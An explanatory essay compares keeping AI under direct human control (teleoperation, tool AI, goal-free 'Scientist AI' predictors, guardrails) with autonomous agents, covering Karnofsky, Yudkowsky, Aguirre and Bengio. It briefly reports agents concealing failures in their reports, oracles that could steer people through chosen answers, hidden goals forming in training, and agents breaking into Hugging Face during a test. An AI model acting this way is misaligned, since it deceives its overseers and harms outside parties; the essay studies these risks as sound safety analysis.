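# Keeping AI under direct human control: teleoperation and tool AI as alternatives to autonomous agents

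## Remote control, supervision and autonomy: the basic distinctions

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance, seeing what it does and commanding its movements. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), in *Telerobotics*, trace it to the 1940s, when Raymond Goertz began building arms for handling radioactive material from behind shielded walls. Surgeons, bomb-disposal squads and space agencies later adopted it. Some people who worry about powerful artificial intelligence (AI) would like to keep a similar arrangement for AI, in which a person directs what the system does even if it is very capable. Most of the AI industry is instead moving towards agents, which plan and take a series of actions towards a goal without approval of each step. The two camps disagree partly about facts and partly about words, since "control", "autonomy" and "in the loop" each have several meanings.

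### Three ways to cut tissue

When a robot arm holds the blade, a surgeon removing diseased tissue could divide the work with the machine in three ways.

| Arrangement | Who perceives | Who decides | Who acts | Who can stop the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The surgeon, through a camera | The surgeon, movement by movement | The arm, copying the surgeon's hand | The surgeon, by holding still |
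| Supervisory control | The machine's sensors guide the blade; the surgeon watches | The surgeon chooses what to remove; the machine chooses the movements | The machine | The surgeon, on noticing a fault in time |
| Full autonomy | The machine | The machine, including whether to cut | The machine | Nobody, unless someone is watching and has a switch |

Under direct control, the operator moves a leader arm and a follower arm copies it (older sources say "master" and "slave"). Most such systems let the operator disconnect the two arms to rest, as Niemeyer and colleagues explain, and the follower then usually stays where it is. So an operator who does nothing has in effect stopped the machine, but this is no longer true once the machine can carry on by itself.

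Supervisory control dates from 1967, when the engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan modelled it on a boss and a subordinate. The person gives the machine goals, constraints and plans. The machine reports progress and difficulties, but senses, acts and corrects itself without waiting for a reply. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, gives two reasons for working this way. One is latency, the delay between a command and the operator's sight of its effect. The other is that, even without this delay, a machine may have to react faster than a distant person can, for example when it is about to drop something. NASA's Mars rovers are the standard example of latency, since signals take minutes to arrive. According to *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation*, their operators write a program each day for a full day of independent work.

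Real systems mix these arrangements. Engineers have proposed surgical robots that sense the heartbeat and add its motion to the surgeon's commands, so the surgeon can work as if the heart were still. Other systems add invisible walls that resist the operator's hand, much as a ruler steadies a pencil. Niemeyer and colleagues call this shared control, and it shows that a machine can help a great deal while the person still steers.

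The border between supervision and full autonomy is harder to place. A person might tell a household robot to fetch food and leave it to work out every movement. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a review of the field, counts such a robot as fully autonomous because it chooses each action. By Sheridan's definition, it is under supervisory control because a person set the task. Neither usage is wrong, but a single label, or a single number on one of the many scales of autonomy, hides this difference. A fuller description is clumsier but much more informative. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends describing medical robots by what the robot senses, plans and executes, what the AI recommends, how far the work proceeds without input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions and can override the system.

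When judging who caused a harm, ordinary people seem to care most about who chose the means. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave online participants a story in which a user and an AI together caused losses by hacking bank accounts, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the outcome. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 82 and the AI 62. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, they gave the user 51 and the AI 80. When the AI also chose the goal, the scores barely changed, to 48 and 78. The study used one story, with some fifty people reading each version, and it measured intuitions about responsibility, not control. Still, it suggests that people mainly notice the step from direct to supervisory control.

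### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must decide before the system acts, so the work waits if that person is away. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it, but the system continues unwatched if that person leaves.

Published usage of "human in the loop" is much looser. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to people who give feedback, check output or label data, as well as people who make decisions. They trace the phrase to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises serious actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training material. They argue that the user of an AI agent now has all of these jobs at once. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) applies the phrase to someone who can review and steer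 an agent while it runs. In the narrow sense, that person is closer to a human on the loop.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) changes the terms again. It uses "AI in the loop" when a person decides and the AI only advises, and "human in the loop" when the AI drives the decisions and a person intervenes selectively. Under that definition, a company could truthfully promise a human in the loop even if that person sees only the exceptions, which is reason enough to keep the narrow sense of the term.

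Almost all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the present default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop later. One, discussing the energy industry, expected to build confidence in a system and then "incrementally release the human". The exception was a defence surveillance case in which national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, which prevents the move however good the technology becomes.

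### Tools and agents

Tool AI gives information or carries out a bounded instruction, and leaves the choice of actions to a person. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research organisation, for seeming to assume that any advanced AI would have to be an agent. His example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

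Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed body of data. The tool then shows a person that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky observed that in most software, programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, so they can choose to build the tool. The same separation lets anyone who has the tool turn it into an agent by adding a step that carries out the action.

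The word "agent" has no settled definition. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found companies using it for everything from a program that answers one prompt to a customer-support system that works through many steps. They concluded that recent products share the ability to take a goal, break it into smaller tasks and execute those without direct human intervention. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) illustrate the change with the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the researcher types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes up the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and returns the review, so the researcher no longer decides which papers are relevant.

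Tool AI resembles teleoperation for thinking, but the two differ in who supplies the judgement. In classical teleoperation, the operator does. Niemeyer and colleagues assign every planning decision to the person and only the mechanical execution to the robot. Martin and Hamel (1984), two engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote in *Joining Teleoperation with Robotics for Advanced Manipulation in Hostile Environments*, "A teleoperator system is not a robot." The machine contributed strength and tolerance of hostile places, and the person contributed reasoning, which allowed the pair to deal with the unexpected. Most robots of the time worked alone because their surroundings were orderly and their tasks few. Martin and Hamel also foresaw an intermediate class of machines that could work with or without an operator.

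AI can supply judgement as well as movement, or judgement alone. Suppose the surgeon asks an AI where the tumour ends and then cuts by hand along the line it draws. The surgeon has direct control of the blade, on any definition, yet the most important decision of the operation may have come from the AI. Karnofsky likewise credits Google Maps, his own example, with far more intelligence about routes than he has. Unlike the operator of a remote arm, someone using a capable AI may not know better than the machine what should happen next, and may have little basis for refusing what it proposes.

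### Having goals and having permission

Debates about agents often merge the question of whether the AI has its own goals with the question of whether a person approves its actions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) separates the two, as do Chan and colleagues, who list goal-directedness separately from "directness of impact", the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no person in between. They call a factory robot autonomous because it runs for long periods without an operator, but say it lacks agency because it affects only the product it was built to make.

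*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts an AI as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but it would acquire one if its designers gave one category double weight. A language model trained only to predict human text also has no goal. Turning it into an assistant by training it further on people's ratings of its answers typically gives it goals.

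Even without that training, the model can do an agent's work. Outside software writes a goal into the prompt, the model predicts what a person with that goal would write, the software carries out what the model wrote, and the cycle repeats. A model with no goals can run unattended this way, and the model and software together then behave as if they had goals.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose how much an agent does without its user, whatever the agent is capable of. They contrast an agent that has only a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day with a far more capable agent that stops to ask. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can work either way. In its cautious setting, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it asks for approval of every file write and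 every command, so moving a folder of files may take several permission prompts. In auto mode, Claude makes the permission decisions itself, while safeguards check actions before they run. Another mode bypasses the prompts. Users can switch modes during a session with a keyboard shortcut (Anthropic, *Permission modes*), which does not change any goals the model has.

The distinction matters because the two remedies guard against different failures. An AI without goals has no motive to deceive its user, which was Karnofsky's main point about Google Maps. But it can still be wrong, and if software acts on its answers before anyone reads them, the error takes effect. A person who approves each action can catch such errors, but depends partly on the AI's own account of what it is doing. Approval is therefore a weaker safeguard when the AI has reasons to seek it. Mitchell and colleagues, in their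 2026 paper, cite research in which agents concealed failures in their reports.

### Current practice and the four positions

In late 2026 companies sell the leading models as agents and customers use them that way, so anyone who wants AI to remain a directed tool is asking the industry to reverse course. Agents work singly or in teams where one program assigns work to the others. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reported more than 2,000 entries in a single directory of agents in February. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March and opened it to all users in July, and it has since become the default on most of the company's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Even in June, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

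There are four main positions on whether AI should, or could, stay under direct human control. Karnofsky argues that AI can remain a tool, which computes and displays results while a person chooses what to do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and only estimates how probable an answer is. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects such restraint to fail because agents will outperform tools and people will want the better system. Others accept agents but try to keep them under supervision. Feng and colleagues would have developers set the degree of autonomy deliberately, and the 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues favours partly autonomous systems but opposes fully autonomous ones. The four sides disagree about whether an AI without goals stays that way once people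 build software around it, and whether a person who approves an AI's actions understands enough to add any control. They also disagree about how much a human operator reduces speed and quality, whether rivals who drop the operator will win, and whether law could stop them.

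## The case for AI tools that people direct

Karnofsky published his argument in 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worried about advanced AI. The Singularity Institute hoped to design a "Friendly" AI, an agent whose goals would be safe for humanity, before somebody else built an unsafe one. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected a safer option, an AI that makes plans for people to carry out. Google Maps already does this, planning routes better than its users can and leaving the driving to them. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, to be able to handle larger questions in the same way.

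### Separating the plan from the action

The year before, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Karnofsky had written the idea out as a short program. It starts with a fixed body of data, D, and a list of possible actions. For each action a, it predicts an outcome, f(a, D), and scores that outcome with a function U, which represents what the user wants. It then keeps the action that scores highest:

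best action = the a that maximises U(f(a, D))

An agent would carry out the best action, while Karnofsky's tool breaks it into parts and displays what it predicts for each.

Other writers had discussed an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky found that they usually pictured an agent with dangerous goals locked in a box, or an agent whose goal was to answer helpfully. His tool has no goals to contain. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he compares it to Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson could answer aloud as a contestant or list its top candidate answers with a score for each. He also suggested that people who wanted to build an agent one day could use such a tool to test the goals they had in mind before giving an agent the power to pursue them.

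Some critics expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought any such program would end up as an agent. Karnofsky replied that the rewriting could run for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving a better tool. Others pointed out that a tool needs data, and that gathering data is a way of acting on the world. Karnofsky's tool would use the data it was given and, if more would help, display a proposal to collect it. He added that people could stop reviewing some steps once experience had shown that they worked as intended. This is sensible, but it is also the gradual reduction in human involvement that the energy-industry interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* had in mind, so even the original proposal for tool AI contains a path towards autonomy.

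A further objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky did not really dispute this, but he argued that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore the Institute's theories of Friendliness, and that the proper remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His case therefore depends on enforcement, which better tool design cannot provide.

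### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered the same year. He first argued that building such a tool safely would take much the same skills as building a Friendly agent. He then pointed out that no planner can score every possible action on a hard problem. Even route-planning software uses rules of thumb to search only some of the possible routes, and it may return one that is close to the best. The plan therefore depends on how the program searches as well as on what the user asked for.

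Harder problems require an inventive search. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. By his account, researchers took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded with code that works quite unlike human planning. To outdo them, a tool would have to do original computer science and write its own programs. It would then be doing something powerful and hard to predict before it displayed anything, and a rule against carrying out the final plan does not cover the search. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky, who quotes the passage, found it vague and thought ordinary software was a counterexample.

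Yudkowsky also doubted that displaying a plan would help much. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could recommend moving a pawn, but the full reason for the move was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users could not tell from the sequence whether the protein would fold as promised. A tool designed to favor plans that people understand would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader, which Karnofsky wanted to rule out. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which makes the answer true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Scoring the tool on the patient's welfare instead of on accuracy may reward it for lies that help the patient.

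This problem is serious, but it arises only if the program factors in the user's reaction when choosing what to show. Google Maps draws its chosen route by a fixed method and does not test which drawing would persuade the driver. Bengio's Scientist AI is a later attempt to keep the choice of output separate from the user's reaction in a far more capable system.

The difficulty of checking also varies more than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. Anyone can check a 20-move solution to a scrambled Rubik's Cube in a minute by turning the faces, even though hardly anyone could find one. The cancer protein is harder to check, but a laboratory can make a little of it and see how it folds before a doctor gives it to anyone. People can often test a plan without following the reasoning behind it, and Karnofsky's pause between plan and action gives them time to do that. The pause helps much less when the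 effects appear only after somebody has carried out the whole plan, as with an economic reform or a military strategy. People would also be most tempted to use a very capable adviser in cases like these.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky continued the argument in the comments, discussing the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. Yudkowsky described the entry as a blend of 107 algorithms and thought it would be very hard to work out why it made any given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its engineers had good displays that showed them why, and had used them to improve the entry, though he called this an intuition. Neither gave evidence about what the engineers could see.

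Yudkowsky had a stronger reply to the claim that nearly all software already works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without human approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programs that act without consulting a person far outnumber those that do, but people tend to overlook them. In his view, designers usually leave people out of these decisions because human advice costs too much or adds too little.

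Yudkowsky apparently wrote, in a comment under Karnofsky's post, that he did not "completely deny the existence of a safety differential" between tools and agents, but that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool. A weaker version of Karnofsky's conclusion still holds. Withholding the power to act from an AI removes some ways for a plan to go wrong, and it protects people best where they can test the plan before using it.

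### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, draws a different boundary. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would close the "gates" to systems with all three and leave the rest open. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he regards systems with only one of the three as the least troublesome, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model or the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and need "major efforts to manage". Karnofsky's tool would fall into this riskier group if it were both general and very intelligent. Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous, comparing them to a chainsaw in careless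 hands, which he contrasts with a pet tiger.

The combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy matters because people keep an advantage over a system that lacks any one of them. They can outthink an unintelligent system. A narrow system cannot apply its skill to fields its designers never considered, and a system without autonomy does not act until people direct it.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Result under Aguirre's rule |
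|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Low: a person placed its stones on the board | Low: it plays only Go | Above the best human players | Allowed |
| Driverless taxi | High: no person approves its manoeuvres | Low: it only drives | High, but only at driving | Allowed, with major safeguards |
| Programming agent running without permission prompts | High | High: software reaches most kinds of work | High across many fields | At or near the closed gate |

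AlphaGo and the taxi are easy to place, but the programming agent is not, because its user can change how much autonomy it has. Turning on permission prompts gives the same model less autonomy and moves it back inside the gates. A rule about three properties therefore has to cover both what companies build and how people run it, and the latter is much harder to inspect.

Counting a system's properties can also miss how much harm it could do. A program that only broke into computers, unattended and with great skill, would lack generality and so stay inside the gates. The only safeguard would then be Aguirre's demand for major efforts at management.

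He considers such a system controllable only if it meets two conditions. First, people should be closely involved in what it does and should not hand over important decisions. Second, where the system acts by itself, its makers should give a probability that it will exceed its permitted limits, and justify that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, such as the average time between failures. A taxi company can estimate a crash rate because its cars repeat one task over millions of miles and everyone agrees on what a crash is. Nobody has an equivalent list of failures to count for an agent that may be asked to do almost anything.

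Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can fill part of the gap. Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he expects AI to help them prove, for example, that a person can always shut down a large system. Such a proof would be valuable, but it would not show that the person will notice the need to shut the system down in time.

Aguirre would also combine AI components and ordinary software in ways that people can monitor. The combined system could be very general and capable even though no component came close to AGI. But a language model without goals can behave like an agent once software runs it in a loop, and a well-made collection of tools could do the same. The safety of Aguirre's system depends on who is allowed to change the connections between its parts.

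He wrote in 2025 that close human involvement was "the character of most current AI systems". That description quickly became dated, as the spread of auto mode in Claude Code shows.

### A Better Path for AI

In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute published *A Better Path for AI*, a series of essays in which Aguirre develops the proposal. According to the notes to its interview *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he describes races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence, which can concentrate power and weaken people's ability to run their own lives. His case is much broader than Karnofsky's worry that an AI might deceive its user, because he also objects to a companion program that works as intended and takes the place of a friend.

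The series builds on the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose signatories agree that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". By itself, this principle would permit almost any agent, since someone who switches off permission prompts has chosen to delegate. A second, stricter principle gives people "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". Companies can grant authority by adding a button, but capacity depends on whether the person understands what is on the screen, so Yudkowsky's objection about plans too complex to follow applies here.

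The launch text for the series, which the blog Donline (2026) reposted, lists oversight that grows stricter with capability and risk, limits on computing power, and a framework of responsibility meant to create a market incentive for controllable tools. It also describes tool AI as "economically competitive". This claim is more plausible if it means that tools would compete well once the makers of agents had to pay for the harm agents cause, since tools that could already compete on equal terms would hardly need the extra incentive.

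Other supporters of AI that assists people argue for it on grounds other than catastrophic risk. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) accept that automation is sometimes good, but argue that too much AI research aims at replacing workers completely. They blame economic incentives and the intellectual habits of computer science. They think nothing in the technology itself forces it towards automation, and that people and AI working together could do more than the field now attempts. Their argument would support changing research priorities even if autonomous agents were perfectly safe, but it gives no reason to forbid such agents.

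### Risk at each step

Aguirre worries most about a threshold, while Mitchell and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents that the more control users give up, the greater the risk to people. Their scale ranks systems by how much the AI model determines what a program does. At the lowest level, the model produces text that has no effect on the program's next step. At successively higher levels, it chooses between branches of the program, selects which functions to run and with what inputs, and determines whether the program continues to another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

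An email assistant becomes riskier as it gains abilities. If it only drafts replies, the user can fix a mistake with a minute of editing. Once it can send them, a mistake reaches other people. If it can also read files to decide what to write, it may reveal something private. If it can write and run its own programs, the user can no longer list in advance what might go wrong. Each added ability also lets an outsider who tricks the assistant do more with it.

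The paper's cautionary example comes from 1980, when American warning computers falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared the report with other warning systems and found the error. The case is good evidence for leaving time to check before an irreversible act. It also shows that the officers needed a second source of information, without which their presence might have achieved little. (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in 2026 that agents can wear down the oversight people are supposed to provide.)

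The scale is based on an argument about how programs work, not on measurements of harm at each level. It also leaves out what the program has access to. A model that writes and runs its own code on an isolated computer may endanger nobody, while one that can call only a single function could do great damage if that function transfers money. But if an assistant's access stays the same, removing the need for a person's approval almost certainly adds some risk, unless the person was approving everything anyway. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models where the paper's authors had worked. People who hold this view can cite the intrusion as the kind of event they feared.

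Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy brings benefits as well as risks, but they firmly oppose the highest level of autonomy, where a model can write and run code beyond any limits its developers set.

### What the supporters would give up

Tool AI would probably bring some benefits later than autonomous AI could. Aguirre expects tools to deliver most of what people want, since the world already has nuclear physicists and biologists who could do far more with better instruments. But he admits that cures for disease would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because humanity can build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

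People who die while autonomous AI is delayed would not benefit from waiting. About 60 million people die each year. If autonomous AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 60 million preventable deaths, a little under one per cent of the world's population. By this crude estimate, waiting saves lives if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about one percentage point. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller than that, or that tools would find the same cures nearly as fast, will reach a different answer, and nobody can measure either quantity well.

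Aguirre expects fewer workers to lose their whole occupation if people use directed tools instead of autonomous agents. He still thinks "huge labor displacement" is probable over a period of years, because one person with a good tool can do the work of several. He suggests giving everyone a basic income or a share of assets, and changing how society values work that is hard to automate.

Misuse also remains a risk, because a tool that follows its user's instructions will follow a malicious user's too. A person who wants a chemical weapon may find a patient adviser more useful than an unpredictable agent. Aguirre answers the question of whether society can manage such tools with "a clear...maybe", but only for systems about as powerful as the best of 2025, which the leading models have since well surpassed.

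Aguirre would restrict the public release of powerful models to keep dangerous tools from people who would misuse them, because anyone who can download and modify a model can usually remove its safeguards. This is awkward for someone who also fears concentrated power, since it leaves the strongest systems with a few companies and governments. Besides his proposed legal measures, he would like publicly owned AI, payment for the people whose data trained the models, and assistants that put their users' interests ahead of their makers'. He concedes that none of these will appear by default.

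## The case for AI that answers questions but has no goals

Karnofsky and Aguirre rely on people to decide whether to act on an AI's proposals. That safeguard is weaker if the AI has reasons to mislead the people deciding. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors want to remove those reasons by building a model with no goals. A person could still approve each action, but safety would no longer depend on that person spotting a deception.

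### Oracles

The proposal builds on earlier work on oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which sets out the design, cites a 2012 article by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An oracle's answers still change the world because people act on them, so an oracle with a goal could pursue it by choosing what to tell people. Even a harmless-sounding goal could cause trouble. For example, an oracle that aimed to be accurate over the long run might steer people towards a more predictable world, because it would do better there.

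An oracle can also mislead people without having a goal. A model that learns to imitate human writing learns what people would say, which is often untrue. Telling it to make only true statements does not solve this, because people who promise to tell the truth sometimes lie or make mistakes, and the model learned from their writing too.

Other predictions are self-fulfilling. If an oracle announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas if it announces that the bank is sound, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would prove accurate once people had read it, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one the oracle should give. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop his design, gives the simpler example of a footballer who forecasts that his team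 will lose and can make sure of it by playing badly.

Misuse remains a risk, as it does with Aguirre's tools, because removing the AI's goals does nothing about the user's.

### How the Scientist AI works

Bengio's Scientist AI has two parts. A world model examines data and generates theories that could explain the data, written as statements about cause and effect. An inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Given a question and a possible answer, it outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

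The world model does not settle on a single theory. It gives each theory T a weight, using Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

weight of T ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data | T)

The first factor favours simple theories, since each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight. The second favours theories that made the data likely. After scaling the weights so that they add up to 1, the inference machine averages what the theories predict:

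P(Y | X) = the sum, over all theories T, of (weight of T) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose two equally simple theories explain a drug trial equally well, but one predicts that a higher dose will damage the liver and the other predicts that it won't. Ordinary training may produce a network that confidently predicts either outcome, because both theories fit the data. The Scientist AI should put the chance of damage at about 50%, so a doctor would know to find out more before raising the dose.

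Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average over them. It can train on invented cases that the world model generates, much as AlphaGo's successors improved by playing against themselves. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. More computing power should therefore improve the answers even without new data. Uncertainty can come from having too little data to rule out competing theories, or too little computing power to approximate the average accurately. The second kind calls for an error margin around the probability. Researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, and it is unclear how well they would work for a model of the whole world.

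The training data also need preparation. If the internet filled up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, a model trained to continue text would learn to repeat the claim. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording that a particular source made the claim at a particular time, and treating the claim itself as a hypothesis with its own probability. More flat-Earth pages would then teach the model about the people who write them, but little about the shape of the Earth. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs would enter the data as facts. Users could then ask the model whether a claim is true, rather than what somebody would write about it.

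This is a sensible answer to the problem of imitation, but it is incomplete. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state what the sorting must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm. They also assume that the model will extend the distinction between truth and hearsay to subjects where the data contain few direct measurements, and they say that experiments must test this.

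### Why the training should not produce hidden goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defines an agent by three properties, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the range of actions open to it (its "affordances"), and goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others. The paper argues that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one should prevent most loss-of-control disasters. Its proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its only action would be to output a probability, and its training should leave it without preferences.

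Pursuing a goal also requires memory, so the system keeps no record of earlier questions. The more important restriction is on training. The developers score the predictor, as LawZero now calls the inference machine, on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on what happened after somebody used an answer. LawZero calls this "consequence invariance". Training on people's ratings, by contrast, rewards a model for its effect on the reader.

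Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the figure the predictor publishes, provided it lies between a quarter and three quarters. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor required only to be accurate could still steer the marker. To steer it ten steps to the right of the start, the predictor would have to make rightward steps more likely at both +5 and −5. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this because it has to treat left and right as mirror images. If it makes a rightward step more likely at +5, it must make a leftward step equally more likely at −5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence invariance does not prevent the predictor from steering the marker back to the start, since doing so obeys the mirror rule.

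The designers could ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody reads the forecast. That question has one answer, though it may be wrong once the forecast is public. If several different forecasts would each come true once published, separate software would choose among them by a written rule, such as preferring the one that is least specific about the future. Fornasiere and colleagues call answering such hypothetical questions accurately an open problem.

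A hidden goal might still arise by accident. The 2025 proposal relies partly on simplicity: ten extra bits of secret instructions would cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. But a goal could also form in the network that approximates the average, where that penalty does not directly apply. The 2026 paper addresses this case with a theorem:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

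The paper groups all possible predictors by their training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper predicts that R will be tiny, because a disaster would require many false reassurances that fit together, and that C will be modest, because training never rewards such a pattern.

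They argue for both expectations without measuring either. C seems more doubtful. If networks that predict well also tend to plan internally, training could favour networks that plan even though it never rewards planning directly.

A further safeguard is to make the system explain its reasoning. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the predictor scores each statement. The generator does not have to be trustworthy, just as a judge can use a lawyer's argument without trusting the lawyer. Requiring every step to appear in words should make hidden plans harder to sustain, though a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

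### Blocking dangerous actions

The Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

Suppose a hospital's agent proposes to delete a folder of old scans, and the hospital has set the threshold at 1%. One theory, with a weight of 90%, is that the folder holds duplicates, so deleting it has a 0.1% chance of harming a patient. The other, with a weight of 10%, is that it holds the only copies, and then the chance is 20%. The average is

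0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

and the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that trusted only the likelier theory would have put the risk at 0.1% and let it through.

Suppose somebody checks a sample of the scans and finds copies elsewhere. The weight of the second theory might fall to 2%, lowering the estimated risk to about 0.5%. But if the network's approximation could be off by 0.7 percentage points, the true risk could be as high as 1.2%, and a cautious guardrail would still block the action. More computing might narrow the error to 0.3 points. The risk would then be at most 0.8%, and the agent could go ahead.

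Even with a strict threshold for each action, a guardrail may allow a lot of harm across many actions. An agent that took 1,000 actions a day, each with a 0.5% chance of harm, would cause about five harms a day, and a guardrail with a threshold above 0.5% would block none of those actions.

The predictor can screen its own answers in the same way. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance of success and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software withholds it. The newer rule compares the odds of harm if the figure is released with the odds if the user gets no answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would multiply the odds by about 42. Using odds makes the rule strict about rare disasters. Raising a risk from 1 in 10,000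 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the odds by ten, while raising it from 50% to 67% only doubles them, although it adds far more expected harm.

The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because a more capable agent might find a harmful plan that looks safe to the guardrail. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone with a guardrail that capable would use the untrusted agent at all. Bengio's practical answer is that companies may build agents regardless of what he recommends.

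Other researchers have built predictive guardrails from ordinary language models. *SafePred* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer. In tests of short-term and long-term risks, it equalled or beat three other guardrails on every measure. This is encouraging evidence that forecasting consequences can help, although *SafePred* did not test a model without goals. The title of a later paper, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), is a reason not to generalise from one success.

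### What LawZero has shown

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. The governments of Canada and Germany have since provided CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for planned experiments to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

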